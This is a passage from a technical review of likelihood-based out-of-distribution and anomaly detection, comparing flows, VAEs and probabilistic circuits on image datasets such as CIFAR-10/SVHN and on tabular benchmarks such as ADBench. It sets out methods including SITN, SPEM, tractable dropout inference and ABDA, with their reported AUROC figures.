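|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10/CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA/SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| CelebA/CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
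| SVHN/CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN/CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

SITN beats every other score on five of the six pairs and is within 0.003 of the best on the sixth, without using outside knowledge. Bomatter and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, which resembles a practical fault more closely than a change of dataset does. SITN averaged 0.85, against 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the plain likelihood. It did worse than the plain likelihood on Gaussian noise, scoring 0.91 against 1.00, and it scored only 0.60 on reduced contrast.

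The method's main weakness comes from the flow. Images with large patches of constant colour keep those patches in their codes, so SITN flags them even when they are normal CIFAR-10 photographs. Even a perfect flow guarantees Gaussian codes only for normal data as a whole, so an individual OOD image could still have an ordinary-looking code.

Bomatter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false alarm rate that holds even if the flow is inaccurate. With the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images they held out for calibration, the bound at 95% confidence is about 20% for a detector set to 5% false alarms, though the actual rate in their experiment was close to the chosen one. A threshold on plain likelihood allows the same kind of control.

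### Adding noise according to a pretrained encoder

Kim and Yoon's correction builds on their finding that noise added to house numbers makes a flow rank them correctly. They prove that if OOD data q receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, the average log-likelihood of normal data p exceeds that of the noisy OOD data by at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p) − KL(p ‖ model)

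This bound grows with σ. A working detector doesn't know which images are OOD, however, so it can't add noise only to those. Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM) lets a second network decide how much noise each image gets:

score(x) = log p(x + ε), where ε has standard deviation α(1 − λ)

Here λ is the highest cosine similarity between the features of x and those of any training image. The features come from ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.12. The method therefore also assumes that the features of OOD images are less similar to those of the training data than the features of normal images are.

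With ResFlow, SPEM reached an AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10/SVHN and 0.983 on CIFAR-10/CelebA, and it kept or improved the plain likelihood's near-perfect results. It beat the PNG correction, both typicality tests, the background ratio and a mixture model of code density and file size on all ten pairs except FashionMNIST/MNIST, where the background ratio scored 0.972 and SPEM 0.921. With Glow, SPEM had the highest AUROC of these methods on eight of the ten pairs.

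Most of this success comes from the encoder. Using λ alone as the score, without a density model, equalled or beat SPEM on nine of the ten ResFlow pairs, including CIFAR-10/SVHN, where the AUROC was 0.995. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim an advantage over λ. When they fed the flow only the noise ε, without the image, the AUROC on that pair was 0.994. They interpret this as evidence that entropy affects the ranking more than content does. But the noise contains no information about the image except through λ, so this variant can't detect anything that λ alone couldn't.

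One experiment tested whether the flow helps when the encoder is weak by replacing λ with random numbers that were only slightly higher for normal images. On SVHN/CIFAR-10, these numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.759 and SPEM gave 0.816, so the flow did contribute. But the plain likelihood reached 0.997 on the same pair, so SPEM with an unreliable encoder worsens an almost perfect ranking. On handwritten digits with artificial damage, SPEM and λ performed about equally, and both reached only about 0.62 on rotated digits.

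### The scores side by side

The figures below come from different models, so small differences between rows mean little. The last column gives the AUROC before and after the correction on a pair where the plain likelihood worked. It shows a case unfavourable to the correction if the experiments contain one.

| Score | Knowledge beyond the model and normal data | CIFAR-10/SVHN | Another pair | Pair where plain likelihood worked |
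|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | Second model; OOD data for tuning | 0.930 tuned, 0.851 untuned | FashionMNIST/MNIST: 0.994 | MNIST/FashionMNIST: 0.979, then 0.087 |
| Compressed size | Compressor | 0.950 with FLIF, 0.787 with PNG | FashionMNIST/MNIST: 0.997 with FLIF | CIFAR-10/noise, VAE: 1.000, then 0.032 |
| Typicality, single images | None | 0.493 to 0.887, depending on the flow | CelebA/SVHN: 0.656 | SVHN/CIFAR-10: 0.980, then 0.954 |
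| Density of states | None | 0.802 | CelebA/SVHN: 0.776 | SVHN/CelebA: 0.999, then 0.997 |
| Likelihood with local intrinsic dimension | None | Not in either 2026 comparison | Not in either 2026 comparison | Not in either 2026 comparison |
| Likelihood regret | None, but only for VAEs | 0.875 | FashionMNIST/MNIST: 0.988 | CIFAR-10/noise: 1.000, then 0.994 |
| SITN | None, but the score ignores likelihood | 0.946 | CelebA/SVHN: 0.986 | CIFAR-10/noisy CIFAR-10: 1.00, then 0.91 |
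| SPEM | Encoder trained on ImageNet | 0.992 | CIFAR-10/CelebA: 0.983 | SVHN/CIFAR-10: 0.997, then 1.000 (0.816 with a weak encoder) |

Image preparation can matter as much as the choice of score. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10/CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged, which blurs them, but 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk instead.

The background ratio, the size correction, the typicality test and SPEM need only p(x) from the density model, so they could be used with a circuit unchanged. SITN and the flow version of density of states need a code for each image, which circuits do not have. Statistical tests for circuits use the values of their nodes instead.

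## Comparisons of exact and approximate models on images

Flows and PixelCNNs, whose likelihoods are exact, assign higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, just as VAEs do, so approximation can't be the whole cause of the likelihood paradox. Little evidence suggests that approximation makes the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues' VAE had an AUROC of 0.193 on CIFAR-10/SVHN using plain likelihood, which is poor but higher than Glow's figures. On the reverse pair, where likelihood works, a VAE reached 0.982 and Glow about 0.99.

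These comparisons don't isolate exactness, because the models also differ in architecture, size and training. Kamoi and Kobayashi came closer to a controlled experiment by making the same change to the priors of a VAE and Glow. The change lowered the likelihoods of unfamiliar images in both models, which suggests that a model's assumptions matter more than whether its likelihood is exact.

Probabilistic circuits offer a different test because they also give exact marginals and conditionals. Two groups tried them on images and drew opposite conclusions, but both can be right because they used different scores. Peharz and colleagues (2018) scored images by p(x) and reported that sum-product networks "know what they don't know". *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (Ventola, Braun and colleagues, 2023) scored images by the uncertainty of p(y | x), found that ordinary circuits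 lack this ability, and proposed a fix.

### Random sum-product networks on handwritten digits

Peharz and colleagues started with a random sum-product network (RAT-SPN) that classified MNIST digits. It took no account of which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way would not have changed its performance. They then trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to minimise

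λ × classification loss − (1 − λ) × log-likelihood per pixel

with λ = 0.2. Dividing the log-likelihood by the 784 pixels gives it a small weight. One nat of classification loss counts as much as 196 nats of log-likelihood.

The network has one output for each digit class, and p(x) is the average of the ten outputs. Peharz and colleagues plotted histograms of log p(x) for new MNIST digits, house numbers from SVHN, and handwritten digits from SEMEION. They converted the SVHN and SEMEION images to MNIST's size and grey scale. The histogram for the MNIST digits was clearly separated from the other two.

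To check whether averaging the outputs of any good classifier would do the same, Peharz and colleagues applied the calculation to the outputs of an ordinary neural network and called the result a "mock-likelihood". Its histograms were wider for the unfamiliar images but overlapped heavily with those for MNIST.

The check rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but the mock-likelihood is a weak baseline. It measures the overall level of a classifier's ten outputs, which training does not constrain because adding the same number to every output leaves the class probabilities unchanged. A VAE or a flow would have been a stronger baseline.

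The experiment was also easy, because the house numbers were more complex than the training images, and likelihood usually works well in that direction. Glow had an AUROC of 1.000 when trained on MNIST and tested on clothing, and Xiao and colleagues left out their results for VAEs trained on MNIST because every method worked almost perfectly. Peharz and colleagues gave no AUROC, so their result can't be ranked against these. An entirely black image would have been a harder test, since it matches the background of every digit.

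### Likelihood as distance to templates

The leaves of the RAT-SPN explain much of its behaviour. Each pixel had Gaussian leaves with a variance of 1, because learning the variances had given worse results. The density of such a Gaussian is at most 0.399, and the logarithm of that is −0.919. No image with 784 pixels can therefore have a log-likelihood above about −720. Multiplying out all the sums and products turns the circuit into one very large mixture:

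log p(x) = −720 + log Σₖ wₖ exp(−½ ‖x − μₖ‖²)

Each μₖ is a template, a complete image built from the leaf means, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The closest templates dominate the sum, so log p(x) is roughly −720 minus half the squared distance to the nearest ones. A house number on a grey wall is far from all of them because MNIST backgrounds are black.

Peharz and colleagues also examined the extremes within each dataset, treating images with log-likelihoods above −850 as the most typical and those below −2,000 as outliers. Each group made up about 5% of the test images. On the simplified account, these thresholds correspond to squared distances of about 260 and 2,560. The outliers among the digits looked odd, and the researchers couldn't read two of them. The outliers among the clothes were low in contrast and filled the whole frame. Flows behave differently, since lowering an image's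 contrast raises its likelihood under a flow. In a template model, a garment that fills the frame can differ from the templates at many pixels, which lowers its score.

Fixed variances also remove the effect that caused the flows' errors. A flow assigns higher likelihood wherever it can predict a pixel precisely from its neighbours, but a Gaussian leaf with a variance of 1 gives a density of at most 0.399, however predictable the pixel is.

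A template model can still be subject to the likelihood paradox. The simplest such model has a single template, equal to the average CIFAR-10 image. The pixel variances that Nalisnick and colleagues measured add up to 189.2 for CIFAR-10 and 155.9 for SVHN over the three colour channels. If both datasets had the same average image, SVHN images would on average be closer to the template than CIFAR-10 images, and their average log-likelihood would be higher by half the difference between these sums, or about 17 nats. Additional templates would fit the CIFAR-10 images better and might reverse this, but we can't tell from an experiment with digits whether they would.

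### Circuits scored by predictive entropy

Ventola and colleagues trained RAT-SPNs on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and tested them on three collections of photographs: CIFAR-100, CINIC (objects and animals) and LSUN (mostly indoor and outdoor scenes). They flagged images with high predictive entropy as out-of-distribution. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, the RAT-SPN flagged only 24% of the LSUN images.

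The experiment used λ = 1, which trains only the class probabilities, so the circuit's p(x) would have meant little and was not tested. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the 2018 result, which came from a circuit trained partly on likelihood and used p(x) as the score.

Like any classifier, a circuit can give a label a probability near 1 even when the image has extremely low likelihood under every class. Exact inference does not correct this, because the model itself implies the high p(y | x).

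### Passing means and variances up the circuit

Ventola and colleagues attributed the failure to the circuit's fixed parameters, which don't reflect how uncertain the learned weights are. Monte Carlo dropout is a common way to estimate that uncertainty in neural networks. It runs the network many times on the same input, randomly switching off some connections each time, and measures how much the output varies.

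In a circuit, dropout switches off branches of the sum nodes. If k is the probability of keeping a branch, a sum node with children Nᵢ and weights wᵢ becomes

S = Σ δᵢ wᵢ Nᵢ

where each δᵢ is 1 with probability k and 0 otherwise. Tractable dropout inference (TDI) computes the mean and variance of S directly, without drawing any random switches. Since the switches are independent of the children, the mean is

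E[S] = k Σ wᵢ E[Nᵢ]

For the variance, note that δᵢ² equals δᵢ, so the mean of (δᵢNᵢ)² is k(Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²). Subtracting the squared mean, k²E[Nᵢ]², gives the variance of one branch before weighting: k(Var[Nᵢ] + (1 − k)E[Nᵢ]²). Adding up the weighted branches and their covariances gives

Var[S] = k Σ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + (1 − k) E[Nᵢ]²) + k² Σ wᵢ wⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ]

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j.

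Product nodes are simpler. Decomposability means that the children of a product node cover different variables, so they share no switches and are independent:

E[P] = Π E[Nᵢ]

Var[P] = Π (Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Π E[Nᵢ]²

A leaf has no switches, so its mean is its ordinary value and its variance is zero. A program can start at the leaves and pass both numbers up to the root.

The circuit for the two warning lights is small enough to check by hand. For the record with the first light on and the second off, both products are 0.09 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With k = 0.9, there are four possible cases:

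| Branches kept | Probability | Value at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| Second only | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

These values have a mean of 0.081 and a standard deviation of 0.019, which exactly match the formulas' results. A circuit with a million switches has too many cases to list, but the formulas can still be evaluated in one pass.

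The same calculation for the ordinary record with both lights on gives a mean of 0.441 and a standard deviation of 0.146, or 33% of the mean, compared with 24% for the odd record. Nearly all of the ordinary record's probability comes through one branch, so losing that branch changes the probability proportionally more. Dropout variance therefore doesn't necessarily rise for unfamiliar inputs, and whether it helps detection has to be tested.

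### Where the method stops being exact

Two branches of a sum node can share nodes further down, and then their covariance isn't zero. Ventola and colleagues offer three ways to handle this. If the structure of the circuit is known, a formula may be available. For RAT-SPNs, in which every product joins a left part L and a right part R, the covariance of two products is

Cov[L, L′] E[R] E[R′] + Cov[R, R′] E[L] E[L′] + Cov[L, L′] Cov[R, R′]

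Otherwise, one can bound the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances, or treat each branch as having its own copy of the shared nodes, which sets the covariance to zero. The second approach takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, while tracking all the covariances can take time that grows with the square of the number of inputs to a sum node.

The last step is approximate in any case. The probability of a class is its output A, weighted by how common the class is, divided by the sum B of all the weighted outputs. The mean of a ratio has no simple formula, so TDI uses an approximation based on second derivatives:

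E[A/B] ≈ E[A]/E[B] − Cov[A, B]/E[B]² + Var[B] E[A]/E[B]³

TDI is therefore analytic, in that it needs no random samples, but its class probabilities are not exact.

### Analytic and sampled dropout compared

Ventola and colleagues compared TDI with Monte Carlo dropout (MCD) using 100 sampled passes. They also tested two neural networks, a plain network of fully connected layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a small convolutional network called LeNet. All the models learned to classify house numbers.

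| OOD images | Circuit | Circuit with TDI | Circuit with MCD | MLP | MLP with MCD | LeNet | LeNet with MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 29.3 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 17.1 | 43.4 |
| CINIC | 29.9 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 58.1 | 95.9 | 15.6 | 92.9 |
| LSUN | 30.3 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 55.9 | 80.5 | 2.6 | 29.5 |

Each figure is the area under a curve that shows the percentage of OOD images flagged at every entropy threshold, not an AUROC, so a score of 30 is not worse than guessing. A model that gave every image the maximum entropy, including the house numbers, would score close to 100. Some of the improvement could come from dropout raising the entropy of all images.

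The error rates at single thresholds show that the improvement is partly real. At its best threshold, the plain circuit wrongly flagged 28.7% of house numbers and missed 21.8% of LSUN images. TDI with a threshold of 0.6 lowered these rates to 13.2% and 10.2%. But the plain circuit was also better than its score of 30 suggests. It caught 24% of LSUN images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 78% at a rate of 28.7%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 0.76, while the single point for TDI gives roughly 0.88.

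This comparison comes closest to a controlled test of exact against approximate inference on images, because both versions use the same circuit and differ only in how they calculate its uncertainty. The analytic version scored three to four points lower than the sampled one on all three datasets, but it is faster because it needs one pass instead of 100.

These results don't suggest that circuits have better class uncertainty than neural networks. The plain MLP scored almost twice as high as the plain circuit on every dataset. With sampled dropout, the MLP scored higher on CIFAR-100 and CINIC, and the circuit scored higher on LSUN. LeNet scored lowest of the three without dropout, so the choice of network matters at least as much as the choice between a circuit and a network.

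Ventola and colleagues also tested gradual changes to images. They trained circuits on MNIST and rotated the test digits in steps of 5 degrees up to 90. TDI raised the entropy at smaller angles than the plain circuit did, without reducing accuracy. In another test, they corrupted images of house numbers in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Entropy under TDI generally rose with severity, except for zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The circuit still classified nearly all of those images correctly, so low entropy was appropriate if it is only used to decide whether to trust a label, but it would be a failure in a system meant to detect that a camera had gone out of focus.

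TDI also requires the user to choose a dropout rate. Ventola and colleagues dropped 10% of branches for SVHN and 20% for MNIST. Finding the best rate for detection would require sample anomalies.

### No direct comparison using p(x)

No study seems to have compared circuits, flows and VAEs using p(x) as the OOD score on the same pairs of image datasets, not even on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) note in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OOD detection with circuits has received little attention, and they compare only scores computed from circuits. Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues also investigated OOD detection in *Membership Circuits*, but with a statistical test built from a circuit.

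Repeating Ventola and colleagues' experiment using p(x) would show little, because photographs are easy to detect for a model trained on house numbers. *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (2019) describes a flow trained to both model and classify SVHN images. It needed 2.23 bits per dimension for house numbers and 7.03 for CIFAR-10 images, a difference of almost 15,000 bits per image. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on SVHN also detected CIFAR-10 images well, but its AUROC fell to 0.213 on images of a single colour. Those single-colour images would be a more informative test than photographs for a circuit trained on house numbers.

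One result suggests that exact marginals and conditionals don't prevent the paradox. A multivariate Gaussian, which counts as a circuit with a single leaf, gives exact likelihoods, marginals and conditionals. Wang and colleagues fitted one to image pixels and found that it failed in much the same way as deep models. A large circuit is far more flexible and might behave differently, but any difference would have to come from what it learned about the images.

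### How well circuits fit images

A comparison on CIFAR-10/SVHN would also need a circuit that fits photographs about as well as a flow does. A poorly fitting circuit could fail because of the poor fit, or succeed only because it measures distance to templates.

Until 2020, slow software mostly restricted circuits to small datasets such as MNIST. *Einsum Networks* (2020) grouped a circuit's sums and products into large array operations, which made training ten to a hundred times faster than with earlier software. The paper divided the house numbers of SVHN and the faces of CelebA into 100 clusters each, trained a circuit on every cluster and combined each dataset's circuits in a mixture. Training on one graphics processor took five hours for SVHN and three for CelebA. Some of the generated house numbers could pass for real ones, but the faces were too smooth and had visible stripes.

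Unlike in the 2018 network, training could adjust the variances of the leaves in these circuits, within a standard deviation range of 0.001 to 0.1. A leaf's density at its mean is about 4 at the maximum standard deviation and about 400 at the minimum, a difference of 4.6 nats per value. Over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, that adds up to about 14,000 nats. This matters for detection because images with very predictable values can receive much higher likelihoods, as they do in a flow. The experiments used SVHN and CelebA, the two datasets in one of the best-known failures of flows, but covered only generating images and filling in missing halves, not OOD detection.

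PyJuice, a software package from 2024, has since scaled circuits to billions of parameters. But Liu, Shao and Van den Broeck (2026), in slides for *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, point out that the log-likelihood levels off as parameters are added. They attribute part of the problem to training. The standard method, expectation-maximization, goes through the whole dataset before each update, which is slow for large datasets. Updating after each small batch is faster, but it makes the circuit fit the current batch and fit earlier ones less well. Their method, Anemone, limits how much each update changes the distribution, and they report better likelihoods and faster training on several benchmarks.

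It is harder to say how circuits now compare with flows and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The ICLR Blogposts review says that einsum networks rival less tractable models on benchmarks such as ImageNet, but the original paper's image experiments used only SVHN and CelebA, and the paper acknowledged that its images were not as good as those from leading image generators. The review also describes a newer design that replaces a circuit's dense weight tables with products of sparse ones, called Monarch matrices. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, this design needed less computation to reach a given number of bits per dimension. That result compares two versions of the same circuit, so it doesn't show how far either is from a flow or a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the published Glow model needs 3.35 bits per dimension, and a circuit would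 have to come close to that for a fair test of detection.

### Robust circuits and detection

Some research on circuits aims at robustness, which can work against anomaly detection. Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PeTeR*, adjust a trained circuit so that it still gives reasonable likelihoods when the data shift. Their method needs no training data. It alternates between two steps: finding a distribution close to the original circuit to which the current circuit gives low likelihoods, and then adjusting the current circuit to raise them. In symbols, it looks for the circuit P that achieves

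max over P, min over Q, of E_Q[log P(x)]

where Q must stay within a distance ε of the original circuit. The distance is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to the records that turns one distribution into the other.

The experiments measured likelihood, not OOD detection, and used seven datasets of binary records instead of images, but they suggest how robustness could affect a detector. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the ordinary circuit had an average log-likelihood of −79.97 on clean records and −97.00 after five random changes to each record. After the adjustment with ε = 5, the averages were −84.23 and −91.18. The adjustment thus reduced the gap between clean and altered records from 17 nats to 7, and from 38 to 12 when the changes were chosen to lower the ordinary circuit's likelihood as much as possible.

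A smaller gap is desirable if the changes are harmless noise that the circuit should tolerate. If the changes are the anomalies, a smaller gap tends to make them harder to separate from normal records with a threshold on p(x). The effect on the AUROC also depends on how widely the likelihoods of individual records vary, which these averages don't show.

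## Benchmarks on tabular data

A record in a bank's database or a factory log usually has a few dozen values, compared with thousands in an image, and it has no neighbouring pixels that a model can predict from each other. Failures on images are therefore a poor guide to how a likelihood threshold works on tables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a likelihood threshold on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection.

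### A plain flow on 47 datasets

For each dataset, they trained a flow on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. They used the flow's uncorrected log-likelihood as the score. They ran 13 other detectors on the same data, six classical and seven based on neural networks, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the flow and the five detectors closest to it in mean AUROC.

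| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank out of 14 | Share of datasets where it ranked ninth or lower | Mean AUROC with the best settings for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 6% | 0.8691 |
| DRL (neural network) | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 9% | 0.8596 |
| ICL (neural network) | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 26% | 0.8492 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 26% | 0.8447 |
| NeuTraLAD (neural network) | 0.8081 | 6.17 | 30% | 0.8391 |
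| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 6.23 | 21% | 0.8036 |

The flow ranked ninth or lower on only three datasets, all of them medical, and its AUROC on each was above 0.97.

These results depend partly on labelled anomalies, which Kim and colleagues needed to choose each method's settings. They tried up to 27 combinations per method and kept the one with the highest AUROC averaged over the same 47 datasets. Nearly every method had this advantage, though, and it doesn't seem to explain the flow's lead. When each method used its best settings on each dataset (last column), the flow still came first, but its lead over DRL shrank from 0.021 to about 0.010.

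The flow was NICE, whose volume term is constant, so the score depends only on how far the record's code lies from the centre of the Gaussian. The constant volume term is unlikely to be the whole reason for NICE's success on tables, because Nalisnick and colleagues' constant-volume Glow still assigned too high a likelihood to images of house numbers. RealNVP, whose volume term varies, also did well on ADBench, with a mean AUROC of 0.8480.

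### When a low AUROC counts as a paradox

On some datasets every detector does badly, and a low AUROC for the flow may then reflect the data more than the model. Kim and colleagues therefore define the paradox by comparison with rivals. It occurs on a dataset if

- the share of rivals with a higher AUROC than the likelihood is greater than β, and
- the smallest lead among those rivals is greater than γ.

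CIFAR-10 against SVHN fits this definition easily, because Glow's AUROC is about 0.06 and other detectors exceed 0.9.

The yeast dataset, which describes proteins from yeast cells, is an exception. The flow's AUROC there was 0.4652. Seven of the 13 competing methods did better, though one of them by only 0.0002. Eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.6315. Yeast can reasonably be called a hard dataset, but the flow still tended to assign higher likelihoods to anomalies than to normal examples.

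The definition makes a paradox very hard to find because it uses the smallest lead any rival has over the flow. A single rival that barely beats the flow rules out a paradox, however far ahead the others are. Kim and colleagues first tried values of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, but no rival led the flow by more than 0.1663 on any dataset, so no dataset could have qualified. They then lowered γ and found the first case only below 0.001, on Lymphography, where the flow's AUROC is 0.975. Counting the datasets with low scores is a better way to measure how rare reversals are. The flow scored below 0.5 on one of 47 datasets and between 0.5 and 0.6 on four more.

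Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier trained RealNVP on two tables of particle-physics measurements, HEPMASS and MINIBOONE. OOD records received lower likelihoods on average, but the overlap was large, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.88 over four tests. Kim and colleagues object that, without other detectors for comparison, these tests can't show whether the flow or the data caused the overlap. The objection is fair, but the two sets of results don't conflict, because a mean AUROC of 0.8575 also implies that an anomaly receives a higher likelihood than a normal record in about one pair in seven.

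### Fewer dimensions

One of the study's two explanations for why reversals are rare is that tables have fewer features than images. Most ADBench datasets have under 100, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The argument extends Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy identity. If the features are independent, the difference in average log-likelihood between normal and anomalous records is a sum over features. If anomalies vary so little that they score higher on average, adding features can widen the gap. Kim and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the difference falls in proportion to the number of features, and extend the result to features that depend on each other within separate blocks.

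This explains how a reversal grows, but not why reversals are rare in tables. The earlier Gaussian example, in which anomalies have half the standard deviation of normal data, also reverses the ranking in low dimensions. The true density has an AUROC of 0.30 with one feature, 0.20 with two and 0.02 with ten, so a table with ten columns is wide enough for an almost complete reversal. If reversals are rare, the more likely reason is that anomalies in most tables vary at least as much as normal records.

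Experiments on images support the same reading. Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis to reduce images to a smaller number of roughly independent values, and then trained RealNVP on those:

| Training data/OOD data | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100/SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA/SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
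| SVHN/CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Using fewer components weakened the reversal, but it also weakened detection on the pair of datasets where likelihood worked. Even with 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has columns, images of house numbers still tended to score higher than the training images.

The evidence from real tables is limited. InternetAds, the widest dataset in ADBench, has 1,555 features. Kim and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.818 after reducing it to 500 principal components and 0.858 after reducing it to 450, but the flow scored higher, 0.875, with all the original features. They describe the result as consistent with their explanation but not conclusive.

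Kim and colleagues also tested four kinds of artificial anomaly based on a dataset of satellite measurements, and the flow scored above 0.99 on each. They made the anomalies by spreading records out, moving them far away, drawing them uniformly from a wider range, or breaking the links between features. These changes could hardly have produced a reversal, because none of them makes the data less varied. Data from a sensor stuck at its average value would be a more revealing test.

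### Weaker correlation between features

The other explanation is that the columns of a table, such as age, income and postcode, are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Correlation coefficients compare only two features at a time, so Kim and colleagues estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. Strong correlation gives a low ratio. The ratio was at most 0.02 for four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tabular datasets.

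This shows that images and tables differ, but not that the difference is related to detection. To look for a link, Kim and colleagues examined the 28 datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, and found that 82% of them had a ratio below 0.5. This figure means little without the same percentage for the other 19 datasets, which could be just as high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in subject, type of anomaly and difficulty, and that their findings may not hold for wide tables of closely related features, such as measurements of gene activity.

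### Random forests as circuits

None of the 13 competing methods was a probabilistic circuit. One way to get a circuit for tabular data is to convert a random forest, a very common classifier for tables. A forest combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts a record into one of many cells by testing the record's features, then predicts the class from the training records in that cell.

Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020), in *Joints in Random Forests*, turn each question in a decision tree into a sum node weighted by the share of training records that went each way. They replace each cell with a distribution fitted to the training records inside it. A record falls into only one cell of each tree, so its likelihood under that tree is the cell's share of the training records multiplied by the density within the cell. If a cell holds 40 of 100 training records and has a density of 0.5 at x,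 then p(x) is 0.2. If the distribution in each cell also treats the class as independent of the features, the converted tree classifies complete records exactly as the original did. A further sum node averages the trees to give one likelihood for the whole forest. Correia and colleagues call the converted models Generative Forests.

One outlier detection test used chemical measurements of wine. One forest was trained on white wines and another on reds, each to predict whether a wine had a quality score of at least 6. Each forest's log p(x) was then used to tell new wines of its training colour from wines of the other. The AUROC was 0.988 for the white-wine forest and 0.983 for the red-wine forest. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training record and averages them, scored 0.987 and 0.985, respectively.

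The forests therefore matched a dedicated density model, even though their splits had been chosen to predict quality. But the task was too easy to reveal much difference between detectors. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Joints in Random Forests* (2020), one reviewer complained that the outlier experiment used a single dataset and compared the method only with kernel density estimation. The reviewer also doubted that trees built to predict one label would model the data better than an ordinary circuit, and mentioned isolation forest as a popular alternative. The published paper includes a second test, on images of digits, in which the forest scored 0.992 and kernel density estimation 0.977, but it does not compare the method with isolation forest.

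### Automatic Bayesian Density Analysis

*Automatic Bayesian Density Analysis* (Vergari, Molina and colleagues, 2019) compared a circuit with standard outlier detectors on ten datasets. Its method, ABDA, is designed for tables whose columns hold different types of data. A count, a price and a postcode need different distributions, and someone normally has to choose them.

ABDA first builds a sum-product network in the usual way, by repeatedly splitting the records and columns. Each leaf is a mixture of several candidate distributions, such as a Gaussian and a gamma for a continuous column, or a Poisson and a geometric for counts. ABDA then finds plausible weights and parameters by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each unknown quantity given the current values of the others. The network gives an exact likelihood for any one set of parameters, but averaging over the sampled sets only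 approximates the full Bayesian answer.

In the outlier experiment, ABDA was used to detect anomalies in unlabelled data, with −log p(x) as the score. The experiment compared it with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the data; the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours; and a histogram method that scores each column separately.

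| Dataset | One-class SVM | Local outlier factor | Histograms | ABDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloi | 0.517 | 0.742 | 0.529 | 0.472 |
| Thyroid | 0.462 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.849 |
| Breast | 0.458 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.984 |
| Kdd99 | 0.534 | 0.464 | 0.876 | 0.998 |
| Letter | 0.634 | 0.866 | 0.605 | 0.704 |
| Pen-global | 0.469 | 0.873 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| Pen-local | 0.441 | 0.987 | 0.643 | 0.909 |
| Satellite | 0.521 | 0.835 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
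| Shuttle | 0.894 | 0.663 | 0.985 | 0.786 |
| Speech | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.470 |

ABDA was best on five datasets and had the highest mean, about 0.80 against 0.75 for the local outlier factor. It scored below 0.5 on Speech, where no method worked, and on ALOI, where the local outlier factor reached 0.742. In Kim and colleagues' study, the flow also trailed the local outlier factor on ALOI, 0.548 to 0.697. ABDA and the flow probably did poorly there because some anomalies are unusual only compared with very similar records. A record just outside a tight cluster can have a higher density than normal records in a looser cluster, so any threshold on p(x) that catches the anomaly also flags those normal records.

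### Circuits, flows and VAEs on the same tables

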